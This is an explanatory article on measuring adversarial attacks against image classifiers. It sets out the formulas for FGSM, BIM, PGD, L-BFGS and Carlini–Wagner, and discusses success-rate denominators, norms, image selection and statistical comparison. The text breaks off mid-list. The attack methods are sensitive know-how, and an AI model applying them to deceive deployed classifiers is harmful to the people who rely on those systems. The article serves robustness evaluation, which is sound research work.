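# Measuring and comparing adversarial attacks on image classifiers, and how confidence scores affect the result

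## What do the attacks do, and what are logits and softmax probabilities?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually by a limited amount, so that a classifier mislabels it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found that they could make a network give a label they chose by changing an image in ways that people could hardly see. In one demonstration, they slightly altered a set of photographs, and AlexNet, a leading image network at the time, labelled all of them "ostrich".

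An attack is a procedure for making such images. Researchers have published dozens of attacks and compare them by how often they succeed, how much they change the image, how much computing they need and how confident the classifier is in its wrong answer. The same attacks can rank differently on different measures. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) re-ran 102 implementations of published attacks under common conditions, because papers kept reporting that new attacks beat earlier ones, but each paper used different models, metrics and computing budgets.

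In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class in advance and succeeds only if the classifier outputs that class. In an untargeted attack, any wrong class will do. The difference is large on a dataset with many similar classes. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, contains several breeds of sled dog, so an untargeted attack may succeed just by making the classifier mistake one breed for another.

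The attacks described here also need the model's gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each pixel value, giving how fast some score would rise if that pixel value rose slightly. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network, which requires the network's weights. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the model, and black-box when the attacker knows little or nothing about it, though they may be able to submit inputs and read outputs.

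"Limited in size" needs a ruler. Write $x$ for the original image and $\delta$ for the change, so that the altered image is $x+\delta$. Four norms are in common use:

- $L_0$ counts the pixels that changed, by any amount.
- $L_1$ adds up the absolute sizes of the changes.
- $L_2$ is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value.

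If one grey pixel gets brighter by 0.03, another gets darker by 0.04 and the rest don't change, then $L_0=2$, $L_1=0.07$, $L_2=0.05$ and $L_\infty=0.04$. Some papers use pixel values from 0 to 1 and others use 0 to 255, so a limit of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the 0 to 1 scale.

### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit. Write $Z_i$ for the logit of class $i$. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

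$$p_i = \frac{e^{Z_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a photograph the logits 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for ship. The exponentials are 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which sum to 171.2. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Cat has both the highest logit and the highest probability, because softmax does not change the order. The softmax confidence in "cat" is 0.867.

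The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 105, 103 and 101 give exactly the same three probabilities as 5, 3 and 1. The ratio of any two probabilities is $e$ raised to the difference of their logits, so the ratio of cat to dog is $e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1. The difference that matters most to an attacker is the logit margin, which is the logit of the class the attacker wants minus the highest other logit. If the attacker wants "dog" in this example, the margin is 3 − 5 = −2, and the attack succeeds once the margin is above zero. In an untargeted attack, the margin is the highest wrong logit minus the true class's logit.

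The cross-entropy loss of a class $y$ is the negative logarithm of its softmax probability:

$$J(x,y) = -\log p_y = -Z_y + \log \sum_j e^{Z_j}$$

In the example it is 0.143 for cat and 2.143 for dog. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy of the correct class. An attacker can use the same function with the weights frozen and the image free to move, either raising the loss of the true class or lowering the loss of a chosen wrong one. (Once one probability is very close to 1, the logits can go on moving while the probability hardly changes. This is saturation.)

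Papers differ in their notation and terms for logits and softmax outputs. Carlini and Wagner, whose attack appears below, write $Z$ for logits and $F$ for softmax outputs. Cinà and colleagues write $f$ for logits and $z$ for softmax outputs, and they call the logit a "confidence value". An attack's "confidence" can therefore refer to either quantity, depending on the paper.

### Fast gradient sign, BIM and PGD

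The iterative family grew out of an attack with a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y))$$

Here $y$ is the true class and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attack may make, measured in $L_\infty$. The formula comes from treating the loss as linear near $x$. If $g_i$ is the gradient at pixel value $i$, a small change $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$. If no $\delta_i$ can exceed $\epsilon$ in size, this sum is largest when every pixel value moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient, which raises the loss by about $\epsilon\sum_i |g_i|$. Each term is tiny, but the sum can be large because a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values.

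Goodfellow and colleagues tested the same attack on two models using MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with $\epsilon=0.25$ on the 0–1 scale. A shallow softmax classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A deeper "maxout" network got fewer wrong, 89.4%, but its average confidence was higher, at 97.6%.

The straight-line approximation gets worse with distance, and an obvious remedy is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called this the basic iterative method, or BIM:

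$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_n + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_n,y))\}$$

Each round computes the gradient at the current image, moves every pixel value by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign, and then clips any value that is more than $\epsilon$ from the original or outside the valid range, moving it back to the nearest allowed value. With $\epsilon=8$ on the 0–255 scale, a pixel value that started at 250 must stay between 242 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues used $\alpha=1$ and set the number of rounds to the smaller of $\epsilon+4$ and $1.25\epsilon$, which gives 10 rounds for $\epsilon=8$ and 20 for $\epsilon=16$. They chose this rule heuristically, to let a pixel reach the edge of its allowed range without using too much computation. The attack is also called I-FGSM, IFGS and iterative gradient sign.

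On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the iterative method BIM fooled the Inception v3 network more often than the single-step method did for $\epsilon$ below 48, and stopped improving above that. The single-step method reduced accuracy almost to zero at $\epsilon=128$, but it did so by changing every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$, which also made the images unrecognisable to people.

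A targeted attack changes the plus sign to a minus and replaces the true class with the target class, so each step lowers the loss for the target class. Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability for the original image, which produces errors such as classifying a dog as an airplane.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is nearly the same thing. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the update as

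$$x_{n+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x_n + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_n,y))\right)$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed changes and $\Pi$ is projection, which moves a point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. For an $L_\infty$ limit, projection is just the per-pixel clipping of BIM. For an $L_2$ limit it shrinks $\delta$ until its length is $\epsilon$. Mądry and colleagues themselves described multi-step FGSM as "essentially" PGD. What they added in practice was a random starting point inside the allowed region and, if wanted, several restarts from different points.

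On MNIST they used $\epsilon=0.3$ and 40 steps of 0.01. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, they used $\epsilon=8$ and steps of 2 on the 0–255 scale, with 7 steps in training and 20 in their hardest test. To see how much the starting point mattered, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, although the end points were far apart. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much better maxima than PGD. The experiment measured cross-entropy, so it is weaker evidence for the conjecture when applied to other losses.

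### L-BFGS and Carlini–Wagner

The attacks that papers call "optimisation-based" begin from another question: how small a change is enough? Szegedy and colleagues posed it directly. Given an image $x$ and a target class $t$, find the change $\delta$ that

$$\text{minimises } \|\delta\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x+\delta)=t,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^m$$

where $C$ is the classifier's predicted label and the last condition keeps every one of the $m$ pixel values valid. The condition on the label is the hard part. A label jumps from one class to another and gives a gradient method nothing to follow. So they replaced the condition with a penalty and minimised

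$$c\,\|\delta\|_2 + J(x+\delta,t)$$

using L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm that can respect limits on each variable. The constant $c$ sets the exchange rate between a small change and a low loss for the target class. If $c$ is too large, the image never leaves home; if it is too small, the attack succeeds with a needlessly big change. The attacker therefore solves the problem again and again for different values of $c$ and keeps the closest image that works. (The 2013 paper asks for the smallest $c$ that succeeds. With $c$ multiplying the distance, the closest image should come from the largest.)

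Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept this structure and rebuilt most of the parts. Their $L_2$ attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The constant $c$ now multiplies the misclassification term, so a large $c$ favours success, whereas in the older formula it favoured closeness. The loss $f$ is a margin loss, built from differences between logits without the softmax function. Carlini and Wagner chose it after trying seven candidates. They also replaced the explicit limits on pixel values with a change of variable, setting $x+\delta=\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$ and optimising over $w$. This keeps pixel values between 0 and 1 for any $w$, so any general-purpose optimiser will work. They mostly used Adam.

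They use a modified binary search to find the smallest $c$ that yields a misclassified image. In their MNIST tests, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1 and always succeeded with $c$ above 1, but the higher values changed the image more. To compare the seven losses, they ran 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 optimiser steps in each, or 200,000 steps per image. Mądry and colleagues used 20 steps in their hardest CIFAR-10 test.

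The parameter $\kappa$ (kappa) sets how far the target's logit must lead the others before $f$ stops falling. For the photograph with logits 5, 3 and 1, let the target be "dog". The inner difference is 5 − 3 = 2, the logit margin with its sign reversed. As the attack raises the dog logit relative to the cat logit, $f$ falls, reaching 0 when the two are equal. With $\kappa=0$, $f$ stops falling there, so only the distance term is left to reduce, and the resulting image sits almost exactly on the boundary between the two classes. With $\kappa=10$, $f$ keeps falling until the dog logit leads by 10, where the softmax probability of dog is about 22,000 times that of cat. Carlini and Wagner used $\kappa=0$ by default and raised it as far as 40 to make strongly misclassified images, which they then tried on other models.

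### Fixed budget or smallest change

The labels "iterative" and "optimisation-based" overlap, since PGD solves an optimisation problem and the Carlini–Wagner attack takes repeated gradient steps. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) rewrote L-BFGS, BIM and Carlini–Wagner as a single update that adds a scaled gradient term to the current image, then applies whatever is needed to keep the result valid and close to the original. This term comes from the gradient of the cross-entropy for L-BFGS, the sign of that gradient for BIM, and the gradients of two logits for Carlini–Wagner.

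Parts of one attack can also be used in another. Mądry and colleagues put the Carlini–Wagner loss inside PGD and listed the result as "CW". On their defended CIFAR-10 network, 30 steps of this hybrid left accuracy at 46.8%, against 45.8% for 20 steps of ordinary PGD. A table entry marked "CW" may therefore be an attack that has a fixed $L_\infty$ limit, doesn't search over $c$, and doesn't try to make the change smaller than the limit allows.

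For measurement, the useful division is the one that Cinà and colleagues draw. Every attack has two things it could reduce, the loss that stands for misclassification and the size of the change, and the two pull against each other. A fixed-budget attack makes the size a constraint and seeks the worst error within it:

$$\text{minimise } L(x+\delta,y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon$$

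($L$ here is low when the classifier is wrong, for instance the negative of the cross-entropy of the true class.) A minimum-norm attack makes the error a constraint and seeks the smallest change:

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_p \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x+\delta)\neq y$$

In both cases the pixel values must also stay valid. FGSM, BIM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks. L-BFGS and Carlini–Wagner, here in their targeted versions, are minimum-norm attacks. A fixed-budget attack can miss an error that exists within the budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the distance a minimum-norm attack returns is only an upper bound on the true smallest distance.

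Suppose someone runs one attack of each kind on the same 1,000 images. PGD with a budget of 8/255 either succeeds or fails on each image, and say it succeeds on 540. The experimenter cannot tell from that count whether PGD would also have succeeded on those images at 2/255, or on the other 460 at 9/255. Carlini–Wagner returns up to 1,000 distances, which the experimenter summarizes as a mean or a median. If the distances are in $L_2$ and the budget was in $L_\infty$, the experimenter cannot even count how many fall under the budget without going back to the images. Cinà and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of attack cannot be compared directly using success rates and median distances.

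Confidence also doesn't show which kind of attack is better, because the two kinds stop in different places. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has flipped, as long as it has steps left and room within the budget. Carlini–Wagner with $\kappa=0$ moves toward the decision boundary, where the two leading classes are almost tied. These objectives would give PGD a higher average confidence even if Carlini–Wagner were better at finding errors.

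## When does an attack count as successful, and on which images?

The most common score for an attack is its success rate, the share of attacked images on which it reaches its goal. The matching score for the model is robust accuracy, the share of all test images that it still classifies correctly under attack. If a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 test images right before an attack and 400 right afterwards, its clean accuracy is 80% and its robust accuracy is 40%. The attack caused 400 new errors, so its success rate is 50% of the 800 images the classifier originally got right, or 40% of all 1,000. Counting every wrong answer after the attack gives 60%, because that includes the 200 images the classifier already got wrong.

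### The denominator

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, divide by the 800, so that the classifier's own mistakes don't inflate the attack's score. With that definition,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy}\times(1-\text{success rate})$$

which here is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A reader who has two of the three numbers can work out the third, as long as all of them refer to the same test set.

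*Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), which is about recognising radio transmitters by their signals, instead divides the number of wrong answers by the number of all test signals. By that formula, an attack that changed nothing would score 20% against the classifier above.

If two attacks run on the same model and the same images, the choice of denominator can't change which one ranks higher, only the size of the gap. When clean accuracy is 80%, a 10-point gap in success rate is an 8-point gap in robust accuracy. When the comparison is between models, the choice can change their order. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared networks trained on both attacked and clean images. Two of its CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with TRADES and the other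 with Jitter, had almost the same robust accuracy (64.93% and 64.92%). The attack's success rate was 19.56% against the TRADES network but 16.76% against the Jitter network, because the TRADES network had higher clean accuracy (80.72% against 77.99%).

The same paper shows why definitions still need to be stated. Wei and colleagues define success rate as a proportion of "samples" without saying which ones, but their formula, one minus the ratio of robust accuracy to clean accuracy, shows that they mean the images the model first got right. Their main results give robust accuracy over all test images, but their transfer results, which test adversarial examples on a model other than the one used to make them, give it over the initially correct images only. A DenseNet-121 network with a clean accuracy of 82.49% therefore appears with a "robust accuracy" of 94.65%, which would be about 78% over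 all test images.

If the success rate is calculated only over images the model initially classified correctly, the set of images differs from model to model. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) report in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* that their three defended networks correctly classified 8,706, 8,174 and 9,006 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Their success rates therefore cover the same images only when the attacks target the same network.

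They also count an output as a success only if it changes the label and passes a numerical check that the change is within the budget and the pixel values are valid. A success rate means little without a budget. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that an attack with no size limit should always reach 100%, if only by turning the image into a picture of something else. For such attacks, they suggest reporting distances or counting anything beyond a set threshold as a failure.

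There is also some disagreement about what an error is. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues list three definitions in use:

- The label differs from the one the classifier gave the original image.
- The label differs from the true class of the original image.
- The label differs from the true class of the altered image.

If a classifier calls a cat a dog, and after the attack calls it a cat, the attack has succeeded by the first definition, although it corrected a mistake. The third definition parts from the second only when the change is big enough to alter what the picture shows. For an accurate classifier and small changes, all three nearly coincide. (Some papers add a further condition, that the wrong answer must exceed a confidence threshold.)

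### Targeted and untargeted success

On ImageNet, an untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any of the 999 wrong classes, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier predicts the one chosen as the target. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so a perfect untargeted attack could never do worse than a targeted one. A targeted rate of 60% and an untargeted rate of 70% therefore can't show which attack is better.

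Real attacks aren't perfect, and Carlini and colleagues note that targeting each wrong class in turn sometimes works better than a single untargeted run. Lowering the true class's score and raising another class's score are different searches, so one can get stuck where the other doesn't.

Two targeted success rates may not be comparable either, because the rate depends on how the target class is chosen. Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class the network rated least likely. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, chose target classes at random for 1,000 ImageNet images. They considered targeted success the more meaningful test of an attack because it is harder to achieve. For a defense, untargeted attacks are the more meaningful test, because it is harder to show that none of them works.

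Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked networks trained on the same pictures at four resolutions, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. Targeted attacks, which must reach a chosen class, needed modestly more distortion than untargeted ones, and the difference shrank as the images got larger. Even a small difference in the distortion required can still mean a large difference in success rate at a fixed distortion budget, if many images need an amount close to that budget.

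Both rates can be calculated from the same set of targeted attack outputs. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions about text and images, does this for one family of attacks. Its "flip" rate counts any wrong decision, and its "target" rate counts only the decision the attacker wanted, over the same samples. If 300 of 1,000 images are classified as the target class and another 250 are assigned some other wrong class, the flip rate is 55% and the target rate is 30%.

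### Swaps between similar classes

Athalye and colleagues had a second reason for using targeted attacks on ImageNet. They doubted that changing a label to a closely related class, such as from one dog breed to another, means much.

Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, measured how common such swaps are. They attacked the 19,025 validation images that seven networks all classified correctly, using PGD ($L_\infty$ budget 38/255, 50 steps) and Carlini–Wagner ($\kappa=20$). Each attack targeted a chosen class on one network. They then tested the altered images on the other networks and collected 289,244 cases in which another network misclassified the altered image.

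In 71.1% of these cases, the wrong class was already among the network's top five guesses for the original image. In 59.6% it was among the top three. They also used the hierarchy behind ImageNet's labels to see whether the wrong class belonged to the same broad group as the right one:

| Group of the original image | Classes in the group | Wrong class in the same group | If wrong classes fell at random |
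|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Aircraft | 4 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

The last column gives the share of wrong classes that belong to the same group. For a canine, that is 129 of 999. A large group does raise the figure, but not nearly enough to explain it for dogs and birds. For mechanisms, there is hardly any tendency towards the same group.

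These numbers come from transferred attacks and may not hold for a network attacked directly. The attacks also stopped once they had produced an error, so the recorded class was probably one of the nearest, and a longer attack might have reached a more distant one. The two attacks gave similar results, though. The top-five share was 71.5% for PGD and 70.5% for Carlini–Wagner, and the share of canine images still classified as some kind of canine was 85.7% and 83.2%, respectively. Excluding the swaps would therefore lower both success rates a lot without favouring either attack much.

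That won't be true of every attack. *Almost for Free* (2026) describes an untargeted attack that runs images through a small 5 by 5 filter. Against a ResNet on ImageNet, at one setting, 39.1% of its successes were classified as "window screen", and the next most common class got 1.6%. At a setting that allowed larger changes, the most common class was "swing", with 20.1%. Most of the original images presumably had nothing to do with window screens or swings, so excluding swaps between similar classes would lower this attack's success rate much less than PGD's.

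One remedy is to require the attack to reach a label that differs more in meaning from the original. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) sorts the 1,000 ImageNet labels into 11 semantic groups and stops the attack from choosing a label in the original's group. Random targets are a less strict alternative, since about one in eight random targets for a dog will be another dog. There is also a reason to count changes within a group as successes. Clean accuracy treats confusing two breeds as an error, so if robust accuracy didn't count it, the two would not be comparable. It seems best to report both the untargeted success rate and the share of successes that leave the group.

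### Which output counts

Suppose PGD runs for 20 steps, and the network misclassifies the image from step 12 to step 17 but classifies it correctly at step 20. This can happen because every step has a fixed size and may overshoot. The attack counts as successful if the attacker may submit the image from any step, but a program that returns only the last image will record a failure.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found this common bug in the PGD code of four widely used libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. They call the situation a "silent success" and recommend wrapping the attack in a function that remembers the best image so far. When one attack returns its best image and another returns its last, the difference in their results partly reflects which image each returns.

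They found a related problem in AutoAttack, a popular package that runs several attacks in turn. When it fails, it returns the original image. This doesn't affect the success rate on the attacked model, but it can lower the rate in a transfer test, because the second model receives a clean image instead of an altered one that might have fooled it.

The tester must also define which image is "best". Pintor and colleagues keep the misclassified image with the lowest attack loss, which tends to be a confident error. A minimum-norm attack keeps the misclassified image closest to the original. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues stop PGD at the first misclassification, which also keeps the change small. If the steps are the same, these rules all give the same success rate but different distances and confidence scores. When the model behaves randomly, checking every step may select an image that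 was misclassified only by chance, so the tester should run the chosen image again and score the new answers.

Rounding can also undo an attack. Attacks work with continuous pixel values, but an ordinary image file stores each value as one of 256 levels. Saving the image moves each value by up to half a level, or about 0.002 on the 0–1 scale, so any change smaller than that disappears. An attack could alter every value of a 299 by 299 colour image by just under this amount, reach an $L_2$ length of about 1, and lose the whole change on saving.

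Rounding affects some attacks more than others. BIM with steps of one level, starting from the original image, keeps every pixel at a whole level, so rounding changes nothing. Carlini–Wagner with $\kappa=0$ stops so close to the boundary that a tiny shift can restore the correct label. Where rounding spoiled a result, Carlini and Wagner repaired it by adjusting one pixel value at a time. Rounding can also break the budget. A limit of 0.03 allows a change of 7.65 levels, so a change that rounds up to 8 exceeds it. If the attacker has to supply an image file, both the label and the budget need checking after rounding. If the attacker can feed numbers straight into the network, the unrounded result is the right one to score.

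### Several attempts on the same image

Evaluators often run more than one attack, and there are several ways to combine the results. Here is an invented outcome for attacks A and B on the same 1,000 images, all of which the model first got right:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---:|---:|
| A succeeds | 400 | 40 |
| A fails | 20 | 540 |

A succeeds on 440 images, or 44%, and B on 420, or 42%. The average is 43%. But 460 images fell to at least one of the two, so the model's weakness is at least 46%. Write $s_a(x)=1$ if attack $a$ succeeds on image $x$, and 0 if it fails. Then for $N$ images

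$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \max_a s_a(x)\;\ge\;\max_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_x s_a(x)$$

The left side is the per-image worst case, and the right side is the rate of the best single attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend the per-image figure for judging defences, because an attacker needs only one method to work on a given image, and averaging in a weak attack makes the model look safer. They add that in practice the best single attack often comes very close to the per-image worst case.

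A small difference in attack success rate can mean a large relative difference in robust accuracy. Shirian and colleagues ran the full AutoAttack package and two single attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that the network had first classified correctly. AutoAttack succeeded on 98.5% of them, and the single attacks on 96.2% and 95.7%. The network still classified 15 images correctly under AutoAttack, but 38 and 43 under the single attacks, so robust accuracy measured with either single attack would be more than twice the AutoAttack figure.

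The per-image worst case describes the model and shouldn't be credited to any one attack, but it does give a reference for ranking attacks. In the table, A found 440 of the 460 known failures and B found 420. Cinà and colleagues use this kind of reference to rank attacks across all budgets.

Repeated runs of one attack with different random starts work in the same way. On 700 ImageNet images, Shirian and colleagues raised one attack's success rate from 88.71% with a single run to 92.43% with the best of five, a gain of 26 images. Comparing one attack's single-run figure with another's best-of-five figure is therefore unfair.

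The success rate also depends on whether you count images or attempts. *DecisionRobust* reports both, as sample-level and candidate-level success. Suppose an attack makes five variants of each of 100 images, and exactly one variant works for 60 of the images and none for the other 40. The sample-level rate is 60%, and the candidate-level rate is 60 out of 500, or 12%.

### How many images, and which ones

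A success rate on 1,000 images is an estimate of the rate on all the images one might have used. For $n$ randomly chosen images and a true rate $p$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For $p=0.5$ and $n=1{,}000$, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, and a 95% interval is about twice that, or ±3 points. With 100 images it is ±10 points, and with 10,000 it is ±1. Here $n$ is the denominator of the success rate, so if the rate counts only images the model classified correctly before the attack, and there are 800 of those among the 1,000, the interval widens to ±3.5 points.

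The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. An attack that succeeds on all 1,000 images would get an error of zero, which is too low. The Wilson interval, which Shirian and colleagues use for their repeated runs, gives 99.6% to 100% in that case.

Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much the choice of images affects the measured results. They used the same 19,025 ImageNet images and seven networks as the study of wrong classes, and added a third attack, a version of BIM with momentum. They drew 1,000 images at random, 10,000 times, and calculated the transfer success rate for each draw. The highest and lowest rates differed by up to 12.5 percentage points, and the average $L_2$ size of the change to the images differed by up to 1.01.

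The 12.5-point spread is about what sampling error alone predicts. For a rate near 50%, the highest and lowest results from 10,000 random draws of 1,000 images should lie nearly eight standard errors apart, which is about 12 points. Results from two papers that each draw their own 1,000 images will usually be much closer than that. The standard error of the difference between them is 2.2 points, so a gap of up to about 4 points could easily be due to chance.

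The more serious problem is choosing images non-randomly. Ozbulak and colleagues found that some images are much easier to attack than others, and that the network's output on the clean image partly predicts which. They divided the second-highest softmax probability by the highest. The closer this ratio was to 1, the more often the image's adversarial examples transferred (a correlation of 0.58 for PGD) and the smaller the change they needed (−0.64 for $L_2$). So testing on images the network classifies with high confidence will give lower success rates than testing on images it classifies with low confidence.

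Even the standard practice of keeping only images that every model classifies correctly is a selection of this kind. Here it kept 38% of the validation set. One of the seven networks was AlexNet, which is old and fairly weak, so the remaining images were probably easy to classify and harder than average to attack.

Dropping the images with the highest and lowest ratios reduced the spread between draws from 12.5 to 7.6 points. Some of that reduction may come from drawing 1,000 images from a smaller pool, where the draws overlap more. The result is steadier, but it no longer describes the whole dataset.

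They also tested uniform noise, Gaussian noise and altered contrast, none of which is an attack, within the same limit of 38/255. These changes altered the predicted label of 9,615 images, about half of the total, on at least one of the seven networks. With a limit this large, part of an attack's success rate may come from images that noise or a contrast change would also have caused a network to relabel.

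Running both attacks on the same images and keeping the result for each image removes much of the sampling problem. In the table, A succeeded on 44% of the images and B on 42%. If these rates are treated as coming from two separate samples, the difference of 2 points has a standard error of 2.2 points and looks like noise. But the comparison depends only on the 60 images that exactly one attack broke, since the attacks did equally well on the 400 that both broke and the 540 that neither broke. If the attacks were equally good, those 60 should split about evenly, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard error of $\sqrt{60}$, or 7.7 images. The actual difference is 40 − 20 = 20 images, or 2.6 standard errors, which would occur by chance only about once in a hundred comparisons. This calculation is called McNemar's test, and it requires the table's two off-diagonal counts,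 here 40 and 20, which can't be worked out from the published success rates alone.

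## How is the size of the change measured, and how close is it to the smallest possible?

Which change counts as smallest depends on the norm. Suppose an image has only two pixels. Near this image, the logit margin rises by 4 for each unit added to the first pixel and by 3 for each unit added to the second, and it has to rise by 2.5 for the label to flip. Each of these changes is just enough (the smallest value in each column is in bold):

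| Change to the two pixels | $L_0$ | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.357 and 0.357 | 2 | 0.714 | 0.505 | **0.357** |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | 2 | 0.7 | **0.5** | 0.4 |
| 0.625 and 0 | **1** | **0.625** | 0.625 | 0.625 |

For a given rise in the margin, $L_\infty$ is smallest when both pixels move equally, because once one pixel has moved, moving the other by the same amount doesn't increase $L_\infty$. $L_2$ is smallest when each pixel moves in proportion to its gradient. $L_1$ and $L_0$ are smallest when only the pixel with the steepest gradient moves. In general, if the margin is linear with gradient $g$ and must rise by $m$, and no pixel hits the end of its valid range, the smallest possible change is $m/\|g\|_1$ in $L_\infty$, $m/\|g\|_2$ in $L_2$ and $m/\|g\|_\infty$ in $L_1$.

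With two pixels the differences are small, but they can grow with the number of pixel values $n$:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

FGSM moves almost every value by the full budget, so its change has close to the largest $L_2$ length that budget allows, and PGD's often does too. On a 299 by 299 colour image, moving every value by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ length of about 16. An attack that minimises $L_2$ doesn't have to spread its change so evenly, so its $L_2$ length will usually be smaller than PGD's. Its $L_\infty$ size may be larger, however, because it moves a few pixels a long way. Carlini and Wagner therefore built separate attacks for $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$.

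It doesn't take much to move an attack from one norm to another. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, added a single term to the Carlini–Wagner objective:

$$\text{minimise } c\cdot f(x+\delta) + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2$$

With $\beta=0$, this is the Carlini–Wagner $L_2$ attack. With $\beta$ above zero, each round takes a gradient step, resets any pixel value within $\beta$ of the original, and moves the others $\beta$ closer to it, so many pixels end up unchanged. Of all the successful images found along the way, the attack outputs the one with either the lowest $L_1$ or the lowest combined penalty, so this choice also favours a particular norm.

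The same norm can also appear on different scales. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once in $L_0$ even if all three of its colour values changed, while counting each value separately could triple the figure. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) gives median distances for one defended MNIST network of 1.15 in $L_2$ and 0.00377 in $L_1$. The $L_1$ size of a change is never less than its $L_2$ size, so these figures can't be on the same scale. The paper's $L_0$ figure, 0.07143, is 56 divided by the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, so it's a share of pixels. The $L_1$ figure is probably an average per pixel as well, which would make the total about 3.

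### Mean, median and failed images

Once two attacks use the same norm on the same images, we still have to choose how to summarise the distances. Suppose attack A needs changes of 1, 1, 1 and 9 on four images, and attack B needs 3 on each.

| | A | B | Better |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Mean distance | 3 | 3 | Equal |
| Median distance | 1 | 3 | A |
| Success within a budget of 2 | 75% | 0% | A |
| Success within a budget of 4 | 75% | 100% | B |

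All four rows come from the same eight distances. The success rate at a budget is the share of distances no larger than that budget, and the median is roughly the budget at which the success rate reaches 50%. The mean depends on every budget at once. If $S(\epsilon)$ is the success rate at budget $\epsilon$, then

$$\text{mean distance} = \int_0^\infty \big(1-S(\epsilon)\big)\,d\epsilon$$

For A, this is 1 × 1 for budgets up to 1, plus 0.25 × 8 for budgets from 1 to 9, for a total of 3. If the 9 were a 90, the median would stay at 1, but the mean would jump to 23.25. Someone who cares about a particular budget needs the success rate at that budget, which neither the mean nor the median gives.

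Failures make the mean distance more misleading, because a failed image has no distance. If an attack C finds the same changes of 1, 1 and 1 as A but fails on the fourth image, averaging only the successes gives C a mean of 1 and A a mean of 3, although A did just as well on three images and better on the fourth. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) points out that the mean distance of such an attack can rise as it takes more steps, because it starts succeeding on images where it had failed before. More computing would then appear to make the attack worse.

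There are a few ways to handle this, none of them perfect:

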